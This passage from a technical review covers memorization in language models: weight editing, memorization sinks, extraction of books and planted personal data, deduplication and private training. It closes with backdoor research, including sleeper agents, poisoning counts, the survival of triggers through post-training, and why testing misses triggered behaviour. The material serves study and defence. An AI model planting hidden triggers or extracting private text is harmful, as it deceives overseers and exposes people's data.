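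A direction that ranks low in average curvature matters little on average, but it could still be used in several ways. A direction needed for one kind of input that appears once in a thousand tokens can have the same average curvature as a direction needed for a thousand unrelated kinds that each appear once in a million tokens. Deleting the second direction would damage a thousand rare functions. A direction that matters only for inputs absent from the 20 million sampled tokens may be indistinguishable from one that does nothing.

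The ranking therefore separates rare uses from common ones, but it does not separate rare uses from each other. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which builds on this work, says that this type of edit cannot delete particular pieces of information. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring some of the text back.

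Other researchers treat flat directions as safe to change. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses K-FAC to confine edits to them, so that changing a fact leaves the model's general abilities intact. *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for learning and unlearning, and argues that networks have enough flat directions to do this. But if those directions also hold rare facts, the changes could overwrite some of those facts, and a test of average performance would barely show the loss.

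Removing one known passage requires a more specific method. A neuron may contribute to several features, so switching it off removes all of its contributions. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) leave the neuron's activation alone and change its output vector to make the next word of the passage less likely while disturbing other words as little as possible. With at most five such changes per passage, OLMo-7B could still reproduce 24 percent of 634 passages under at least one of several ways of generating text, compared with 32 percent for the closest earlier method.

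### Natural text is harder to separate than random strings

How well editing works depends on what the model has memorized. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on 20,000 short children's stories that each appeared once and 100 items that each appeared 128 times. The repeated items were ordinary stories in one version and contained strings of random tokens in the other. They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated items, and switched those neurons off.

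Removing the repeated stories hurt the model's general performance more than removing the random strings. With the gentler of the two methods, only the strings were easy to remove. During training, the loss on the repeated stories also fell along with the loss on new ones, whereas networks typically memorize wrong labels in a separate, later phase. Eichin and colleagues found that memorization and general ability emerge at about the same time in Pythia's training.

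Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear network, that gradient descent doesn't put a natural memorized example in a direction of its own even when one is available. This is because gradient descent in this network finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose memorizing an example means changing an output by 10. The example activates ten directions with a strength of 1 each, and general features also use nine of them. If the weights start near zero, changing one weight by 10 adds about 100 to the sum, while changing all ten by 1 adds only about 10. Gradient descent therefore changes all ten, which alters the general features, and undoing the change later alters them again.

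The theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that the general solution has small weights, and language models are not linear. But it explains how sharing can arise in a network with spare capacity.

### Giving each example its own neurons

If training tends to mix memorized and general material, one remedy is to change the training method. The earliest method covered here is example-tied dropout, from Maini and colleagues. It keeps some neurons in each layer always active and gives each training example a small fixed set of its own neurons, which are active only when that example comes up in training. After training, the researchers switch off all the example neurons.

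They tested this on three image datasets, again with wrong labels on 10 percent of the images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Each cell gives accuracy before and after they switched off the example neurons:

| Dataset | Wrongly labelled training images (share given the wrong label) | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
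|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

Ordinary dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, still let the network fit 99.5 percent of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, so having fewer active neurons is not the explanation.

Among the images whose labels had not been deliberately changed, those that the network lost were mostly ambiguous, atypical or already mislabelled in the original dataset. The atypical ones are the kind that an accurate learner has to memorize, according to Feldman's theory. Accuracy on new images still rose, but this dataset contained thousands of deliberately wrong labels, and losing those could easily have raised accuracy by more than losing useful rare examples lowered it.

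Ghosal and colleagues found that a stricter separation works badly for text. In this method, repeated passages update only a reserved set of neurons, and everything else updates the rest, the general neurons. The general neurons learned less because they were not updated on the repeated passages, which also contain ordinary language. Switching off the reserved neurons then did further damage, which grew as training went on, because those neurons had been active throughout and the general neurons had adjusted to their presence.

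### Memorization sinks

The method that gives *Memorization Sinks* its name avoids both problems. Every passage updates the shared neurons and also activates a fixed subset of "sink" neurons, selected by the passage's identification number. In the main small experiment, 70 percent of the feedforward neurons were shared and the rest were sinks, with 30 percent of the sinks active on any one passage.

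Between appearances of a repeated passage, training on other passages weakens whatever the shared neurons have memorized of it. The repeated passage's sink neurons lose less, because each is active on only about 30 percent of the other passages. Over many repetitions, the memorized details build up in the sink neurons, while patterns common to many passages build up in the shared neurons. The shared neurons can't come to depend on any particular set of sink neurons, because the active set keeps changing.

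Switching off the sinks raised the loss on repeated stories from nearly zero to about two thirds of what it would be for a model that had not memorized them. The loss on new stories was about the same as with standard training.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Up to half of the gap remained, so the shared neurons must still have held information about the repeated stories. The models still did as well on new stories as models with standard training, and about as well as or better than models that saw each story only once.

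The method depends on giving every copy of a passage the same number. It still worked when 10 percent of the numbers were wrong, but much less well when half were. The larger runs calculated the number from a document's exact tokens, so a copy with one changed word would normally get a different number. Smaller models also lost more general performance. The researchers measured memorization only on repeated stories, so their results don't show whether sinks would collect what a model learns from a document it sees once.

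*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) assigns sinks to whole data sources instead of single passages. Increasing each source's sink neurons from 50 to 250 raised a score for the model's memory of that source from about 1 to 5.8, and switching off the sinks still removed the source about as well. But when sources shared more neurons, some of the material leaked into the shared ones. Separating sources well therefore takes up capacity that the model could otherwise use elsewhere.

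### A separate memory for facts

Some recent designs put factual knowledge in a store from which the model fetches only a small part at a time. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) built such a store for rare facts in particular. They sorted 3.2 billion training documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536 groups. Groups at several levels have their own blocks of feedforward weights. For each document or question, the system finds the matching groups and attaches their blocks to a small main model.

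The main model learns from every document, while a block learns only from documents on its topic, so unrelated text can't overwrite the rare facts stored in the block.

One experiment tested models on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the 20 percent of elements that appear least often in the training data, a model with 1.4 billion weights got 17 percent right, or about 4 of 24. With memory blocks, it got 83 percent right, or about 20 of 24. The model with memory was also trained on twice as many tokens and had 21 billion extra weights in its memory, so separating the weights may not fully explain the improvement.

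A better baseline gives the model one general-purpose block of the same size for every question. On seven tests that depend on specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-weight model averaged 51.3 percent with the general block and 54.9 percent with blocks fetched by topic. On six tests of common knowledge, the scores were 64.4 and 64.5 percent. The gain from the topic blocks is therefore almost entirely in specific knowledge.

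When the researchers also blocked access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank in a model with 410 million weights, its score on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 percent. This shows that the facts were mostly in the expected place, but a sixteenth of the bank covers a great deal besides chemistry, so blocking it is much less precise than deleting a single fact. Using the bank adds less than 10 percent to the time needed for a 40-token answer, but the largest model's bank takes up 42 gigabytes.

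Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, looks up short phrases instead of topics. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the last two or three tokens select rows from a table of 5.7 billion weights, and a gate reduces the effect of rows that don't fit the context. The table replaces some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model without changing the total number of weights (26.7 billion) or the number active on each token.

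When the researchers switched off the table in the trained model, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. The difference suggests a division between stored facts and general processing, but part of the loss could come from the table's sudden absence, because the rest of the model had learned to work with it, as with the reserved neurons in Ghosal's experiment. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between training and testing, and report only the two kinds of test for which they consider the result clearest.

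Engram also doesn't separate rare material from common. Its gate opens for names such as "Alexander the Great" but also for stock phrases such as "By the way". Adding four-token phrases to a table of fixed size made a smaller model slightly worse, probably because they left less room for shorter, more frequent ones. Engram scored 5 points higher than an equally large model without the table on a set of difficult reasoning tests, but only 0.2 higher on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. The researchers attribute the reasoning gain to early layers no longer having to work out what a familiar phrase refers to.

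*MoME* (2026) lists several similar designs, including one in Gemma 3, and criticizes them for using little context to choose rows. This is a particular problem for rare facts, because the few tokens just before an answer often don't identify the subject.

### How separate are the weights in ordinary training?

Merullo and colleagues report that their edit can disentangle memorization, while Ghosal and colleagues report that training inevitably entangles it. Both findings can hold because the studies set different standards. Merullo and colleagues removed a broad class of directions and accepted a 20 percent rise in perplexity, along with the damage to facts and arithmetic. Ghosal and colleagues wanted to remove particular stories without harming anything else. A model whose rare and common material overlaps heavily, but in different proportions, would produce both results.

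The designs with separate neurons or memory blocks show that a network can store much of its specific knowledge separately and still perform well, but they are not evidence that ordinary networks do this. If anything, the failure of simply reserving neurons suggests that separation has to be maintained throughout training, because general neurons readily adjust to whatever else is active.

The contrast between stories and random strings is probably the best clue to how ordinary training treats rare inputs. When an input resembles nothing else, the network has little to reuse and may store it in weights that few other inputs need. Most of the long tail, however, consists of unusual cases of something familiar, which the network can store with less capacity by adjusting weights that common inputs also use. These cases should therefore be harder to remove without affecting other inputs.

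## Which training data can be recovered from a model?

Most of the text that researchers have recovered word for word from language models appeared many times in the training data. They can extract a few famous books almost whole, but rarely a phone number that appeared only once. This seems to contradict the long-tail theory, in which an accurate learner has to memorize examples that appear only once in its training data.

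### Two measures of extraction

Researchers usually test extraction by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checking whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The model writes its most probable token at each step, so the result for each passage is either yes or no.

In ordinary use, a model often samples tokens according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed measuring the probability p that a single attempt produces the exact continuation, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

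The two measures can give different results. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 100 percent to 49 of a passage's 50 tokens, but only 45 percent to the remaining one and 55 percent to a wrong token in its place. The yes-or-no test fails every time, although 45 percent of random attempts would reproduce the passage.

A long passage has a high p only if the model is nearly sure of every token. At 90 percent per token, p for 50 tokens is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Even so, someone who can try often enough may still recover the passage. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

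1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does, gives the number of attempts needed for any chosen chance of success:

| Probability p of the exact passage | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | almost 100% | 7 |
| 0.5% | 99% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.1% | about 3 million |
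| 10⁻²¹ | practically none | about 3 × 10²¹ |

At a thousand attempts per second, the attempts in the last row would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Researchers who have the model's weights can still calculate such a small p from one pass through the text, without generating anything.

Much of what a model has memorized may not be recoverable in practice. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages to which Llama 3.1 70B assigns a probability too high to be explained by general predictability. Only 12.3 percent lies in passages that the model would have a 95 percent chance of reproducing in 100,000 attempts.

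Short passages can make extraction look more common than it is. Given Wikipedia articles from its training data, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5 percent of 10-token continuations exactly. It also matched about 1.8 percent of continuations from articles written after its training data ended, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74 percent for the training articles and 0.04 percent for the later ones.

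### Repetition, size and prompt length

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues tested memorization by planting secret strings, called canaries, in training data. Two years later, they extracted real training text from a large language model. By 2022, researchers had found that extraction increases with the number of copies of a text, the size of the model and the length of the prompt (recounted in Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*).

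*Hubble* later provided stronger evidence on repetition by inserting texts into training data a randomly chosen number of times, between 0 and 256, so differences between texts can't explain the results. A model with 8 billion weights predicted a Wikipedia passage measurably better after 4 copies, but exact recitation became noticeable only at 16. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so a text's frequency relative to the rest of the corpus also matters.

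The 8-billion-weight model also needed fewer copies than one with a billion weights. But the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found only marginal differences in memorization between models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and all three memorized much less than earlier Gemma models.

### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent. As a check, they did the same with a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a p above 10⁻¹⁵, so the threshold is very cautious.

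Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but it could reproduce almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table gives the share of each of two books that lies in passages with at least the stated p. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
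|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so most of the difference between them must come from their training. Less than 2 percent of the text of most of the 200 books was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but for many others the figure was more than 10 percent. Longer prompts of up to 800 tokens extracted more text, but the gains levelled off and long stretches of some books never appeared.

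Famous books are probably easier to recover because people copy and quote them widely online. *Hubble* supports this explanation. When it controlled the number of copies in the training data, the smaller model memorized passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the larger one showed only a slight difference.

Companies that offer models as a service add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) prompted four such models with short opening passages from books, and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. They recovered at least 94 percent of each of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, which are still in copyright in the United States, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

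The recovered share of the Harry Potter book was 95.8 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered no more than 10 percent of the book. Runs on the novel *The Duchess War* recovered nothing from any of the four models.

The study covered only fourteen books, including one published too late for any of the models to have trained on it. The researchers chose most of the others because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them, so the results are weak evidence about a typical book. All the tests took place between mid-August and mid-September 2025, on models that their developers have since replaced. The settings differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the models. A more intensive procedure recovered more text from GPT-4.1, so the low figure for that model is a lower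 limit on how much text can be recovered.

### Personal details and strings seen a few times

Noor and colleagues planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, which is used to further train an existing model. Each appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave the model the text that came just before each address or number and checked whether it produced the address or number itself.

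To separate the effect of repetition from other differences, Gemma 2 2B was trained with different numbers of copies of the same 50 strings. None of the strings could be recovered after one copy, but 36 percent could after five, 90 percent after ten and 98 percent after fifty. In the main experiment, almost none could be recovered from Gemma 3 1B after ten copies, and 62 percent could after fifty. The number of copies that is safe evidently depends on the model.

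The models went through the data three times, so they saw even a string with one copy three times. When Noor and colleagues made ten random attempts per string, Gemma 3 1B reproduced strings that had only one or two copies at a rate of about 0.2 percent. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since the text before an email address can contain clues to the address.

The results for pretraining are similar. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that most types of planted string leaked significantly only when the training data contained 16 copies. In *Hubble*, an attacker who already knew most of a person's details could almost always infer a missing one when the training data contained 16 copies of that person's biography. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

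*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can fail to recall even a secret repeated many times in training if the secret was always part of the input, because the model can then copy it without learning it. When training required the model to predict the secret from its surroundings, later recall could become reliable. Changing when the secret appeared, or which other secrets accompanied it, also changed how well the model memorized it.

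Tests on ordinary training data have found little personal information. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says none appeared in the outputs it classified as memorized. But such tests check only a sample, so they could easily miss a few private strings in trillions of tokens.

### Must a model memorize what it saw once?

The Pythia experiments by Huang and colleagues clearly conflict with the long-tail theory. About 94 percent of the passages that the largest model memorized occurred at least once per 5 million training examples. The other 6 percent only seemed rare, for example because they followed a template.

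Part of the conflict arises because Feldman's theory counts distinct examples, while extraction studies count how many times a model sees each example during training. An image classifier usually makes dozens of passes over its data, so it sees even a singleton that many times, whereas a large language model may see most of its text about once.

Several passes over the training data can also make a language model learn facts that appear only once. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, some of which appeared only once. After 15 passes, the model recalled the facts that appeared once.

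The amount of information also differs, because Feldman's theorem is about labels, which take only a few bits each, while a 50-token passage takes about 150 bits at 3 bits per token. A single exposure might be enough to memorize the label but not the passage. This difference can't fully resolve the conflict, because Brown and colleagues proved that some tasks require a learner to store nearly all the information in its singletons.

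A model may also have learned from a text that it cannot recite. In *Hubble*, one copy of a test question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on three sets of questions. Noor and colleagues studied a statistical test that often correctly identified whether a string had been in the training data. The test was almost useless for predicting which strings the model would reveal, scoring 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

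These differences make the theory compatible with the extraction results, but they don't show that language models memorize singletons as the theory requires. Feldman's theory sets no limit on storage, whereas real models have limited capacity and tend to store frequent text first. They would then reproduce mostly repeated text even if memorizing more singletons would make them more accurate.

Large language models may be less accurate on rare text than a learner with unlimited storage would be. Alternatively, most rare text may resemble other text closely enough that a model needs to store very little of it. Extraction tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they measure which training text a model can reproduce, not whether memorizing that text improved the model's accuracy.

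### Removing duplicates

If repetition is the main cause of recitation, removing repeated text before training should reduce it. Kandpal and co-workers recommended this in 2022 after finding a strong relationship between the number of copies of a passage and how often models regenerate it. Lee and co-workers reported the same year that deduplication also improves language models, so removing exact copies may have few drawbacks. Recent studies recommend deduplication more often than they measure its effect.

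Deduplicating the training data does not prevent all verbatim memorization. The Pythia models that Huang and colleagues studied were trained on deduplicated data and still reproduced passages from it. Software that looks for exact matches misses copies with different spacing, punctuation or wording.

*Train Once, Answer All* removed 1,000 chosen passages from the training data of a model with a billion weights, but the model could still produce a significant number of them word for word. One likely reason is that near-copies were left in the data, and some passages may have been easy to predict.

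Personal details can also recur in documents that are not copies of each other. *Hubble* includes models trained on differently worded versions of the same biographies, and an attacker could still recover the details from them. At high levels of repetition, an attacker who supplied only a name recovered details more successfully from the larger of these models than from a model trained on exact copies. A filter strict enough to catch such documents could also remove the varied repetition from which models learn ordinary facts.

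### Training with a privacy guarantee

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, pretrained entirely with differential privacy at a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers tested about a million training passages and found no exact or approximate memorization, but they detected some in every other Gemma model they compared.

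An ε of 2 means that training on one sequence can raise the probability of any output to at most e² (about 7.4) times what it would be without that sequence, plus a δ of about one in ten billion. Suppose a random ten-digit number appears in a single sequence. A model trained without that sequence would produce the number about once in ten billion attempts, and including the sequence could raise that rate to at most about 8.5 in ten billion.

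The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition because each copy counts separately. Some documents could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's data. For seven copies, the multiplier is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and the limit rises to roughly one in 7,000. Private training therefore best protects text that appears once, which ordinary models are also least likely to reproduce.

The protection is expensive:

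| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as models trained without privacy protection some five years earlier. Some of the gap between it and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design. But the gap is widest on trivia, as one would expect if private training mainly prevents a model from learning specific facts.

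Ramesh and colleagues had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them. On scientific topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which is too old to have been trained on the real articles. The privately trained VaultGemma made false claims in place of facts it hadn't learned, rather than just leaving them out.

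Fine-tuning with differential privacy also prevented extraction in the tests by Noor and colleagues. With an ε of 5, none of 9,600 attempts recovered a planted string, even when the training data held 50 copies of it. The formal guarantee can't explain this, because ε rises to 250 for 50 copies, which rules out practically nothing. Most of the protection must have come from the noise added during training. Clipping each example's gradient without adding noise reduced extraction from some models, but raised it from 62 to 83 percent for Gemma 3 1B at 50 copies.

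Private fine-tuning lowered accuracy more in some models than in others. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing is right about a third of the time, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 87 to 74 percent and Llama 3.2 1B's fell from 79 to 47 percent.

Private training limits every example's influence, so it suppresses rare facts along with rare secrets. When Ramesh and colleagues repeated their experiment on invented facts with an ε of 13 or less, GPT-2 failed to learn even the facts that appeared 60 times in each of the 15 passes, or 900 times in all. The dataset was tiny, with five facts at each frequency, and private training works much better on large datasets, so a full-sized training run could need a quite different number of repetitions.

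## Can testing find a behaviour that almost never appears?

A test with 10,000 prompts will almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears once in ten million prompts, but a model that answers a billion prompts will show it about 100 times. If the behaviour depends on a secret trigger, more tests may not help, because they may all lack the trigger. Further training often weakens such a behaviour but does not reliably remove it.

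### Why a dormant behaviour is cheap to keep

Suppose that a share r of the training inputs contains the trigger. The average loss is then

loss = (1 − r) × (loss on ordinary inputs) + r × (loss on triggered inputs)

If the trigger never appears in later training, r is zero and the second term disappears. Two models that differ only in their response to the trigger then have exactly the same loss, so the data gives no direct signal against the behaviour.

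Experiments also show that a dormant behaviour need not make a model worse at other tasks. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on text containing a small share of planted documents that taught an unwanted response to a trigger. Their largest models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for a model of the same size trained without the planted text.

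The behaviour must take up some storage, but probably very little. If the trigger and response take 1,000 bits to describe, a model with a billion weights that can store 3.6 bits per weight has room for 3.6 million such behaviours. This estimate is inferred from storage tests on random strings, not from measurements of a dormant behaviour.

Later training can still damage the behaviour by accident, because ordinary inputs use many of the same weights. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyse one small update, much as Eichin and colleagues did for memorized passages. The update weakens the behaviour if it points against the direction that would strengthen it, and leaves it unchanged if the two are at right angles. In their tests, behaviours persisted better when they were stronger at the start and when ordinary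 training pushed against them less.

In the experiments on rare tasks, unrelated gradients overlapped less in larger models. The reduced overlap that helps large models retain rare tasks may also be why dormant behaviours last. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference.

Weight decay works against a dormant behaviour because it shrinks weights that the training data doesn't reinforce, but it acts slowly during fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes a millionth of a weight's value, or 0.3 percent over 3,000 steps.

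### The number of planted examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting a behaviour took a nearly constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. Large models were therefore not harder to influence, even though they train on more text.

The experiment used 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the others on about 10 or 40. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents, planted at random positions, that were meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

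Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater amount of ordinary text.

This seems to conflict with *Hubble*, where the same number of copies of a passage had less effect in a larger corpus. But *Hubble* compared models of the same size, whereas here the larger datasets mostly went with larger models. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of text separately from model size only for their two smallest sizes, and only over a fourfold range.

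Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that the amount of ordinary data matters little. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many planted examples the model needed to learn this exception.

In another experiment, a trigger phrase made a model switch from English to German. Similar-looking phrases usually did not cause the switch, so a tester who tries a phrase close to the trigger may learn nothing.

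These were all simple, narrow behaviours, and a more complex one may need more examples. Many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, and nobody has shown that the number of examples needed stays constant at that scale. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on ordinary text, the language-switching behaviour slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier training.

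### Survival through later training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known early evidence that dormant behaviours can survive further training. In one example, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when the year was 2024. Such behaviours could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes) and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Later attempts to reproduce this with other models have had mixed results. Some behaviours disappeared under similar training, and a few came back as training continued.

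Hu and colleagues supplied the test that Souly and colleagues had left out. They planted a behaviour in 0.1 percent of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, then trained each model to carry out tasks on a computer, using only clean data. The unwanted response was to run a harmful command. One trigger was a string that doesn't occur in normal text, and the other was a company name in an ordinary file path. For each test prompt containing a trigger, they made 32 attempts and counted the prompt if at least one attempt produced the planted response:

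| Weights in the model | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower than these figures. A rate of 92.7 percent over 32 attempts implies an average of at least 8 percent per attempt. Still, the later training had little effect on the largest model. With the ordinary-text trigger, its success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

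The planted share of 0.1 percent comes to about 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. But when Hu and colleagues reduced the planted text to about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes showed the behaviour.

Other behaviours faded much more. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, to give a planted response to a trigger. At first, all three gave it on every test input with the trigger. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean programming tasks, the rates fell to 8, 20 and 7 percent respectively. Reinforcement learning then barely changed them, leaving them at 7, 20 and 8 percent. Unlike Hu's results, these rates show no clear trend with model size.

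When the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so the rise could be due to chance. They also found that a model's supplier can plant a behaviour in a way that makes much more of it survive.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning taught models of three sizes to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Clean training on preferred and rejected answers then stopped this behaviour, and the models' responses received similar ratings with and without the trigger.

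Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, but training on it left their planted behaviour intact. One possible reason is that the data concerned harmful requests, so it came close to correcting a behaviour about such requests but had little to do with running commands. The studies also planted their behaviours at different stages of training, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

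A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to disturb the behaviour indirectly, for example by teaching the model a second behaviour with a known trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, in 115 experiments on one model with 8 billion weights. It erased about 56 percent of the original behaviours. Others survived in full or in part, and sometimes the original trigger set off the new behaviour instead.

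The researchers then trained the model to respond normally to the known trigger, which removed almost all the remaining original behaviours. Traces of the original trigger could still remain in the model's activations. When the researchers planted up to four behaviours together, teaching the model another one erased only about 36 percent of them.

### What a clean test result rules out

If a behaviour appears with probability p on each test, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

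p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95 percent of such test runs would have found a failure. A clean result therefore gives a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate, which can still allow a great many failures:

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
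| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 100 |

For example, Zhan and colleagues saw no planted responses on 100 inputs without the trigger. That rules out only rates above about 3 percent.

If a model fails on one prompt in ten million, about 999 out of 1,000 test runs of 10,000 prompts each would find no failures. People send language models billions of prompts a day, so this rate would produce hundreds of failures daily.

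The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the tester recognizes every failure. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions are much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate questions. If the tester notices only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

A secret trigger breaks the assumption that tests resemble real use. The rate of a triggered behaviour is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, multiplied by the chance that the trigger works. If no test input contains the trigger, the measured rate will be zero however many tests there are, but someone who knows the trigger can put it in every input they send.

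Guessing is practical only for the simplest triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. Testers are more likely to come across a trigger made of ordinary text, like the file path in Hu's experiment, if their tests resemble the setting where it occurs. But users can also set off such a trigger by accident.

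### Rare answers to a known question

Some failures are rare because the model seldom gives a certain answer, even to a question that testers already ask. Most safety tests take only one or a few answers per question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

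| Model | One answer, always taking the most probable token | 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and with this many samples even a very accurate judge can inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63 percent of the requests. The low figure for OLMo 3 suggests that the judge wrongly flags answers less often than that, at least for OLMo's answers.

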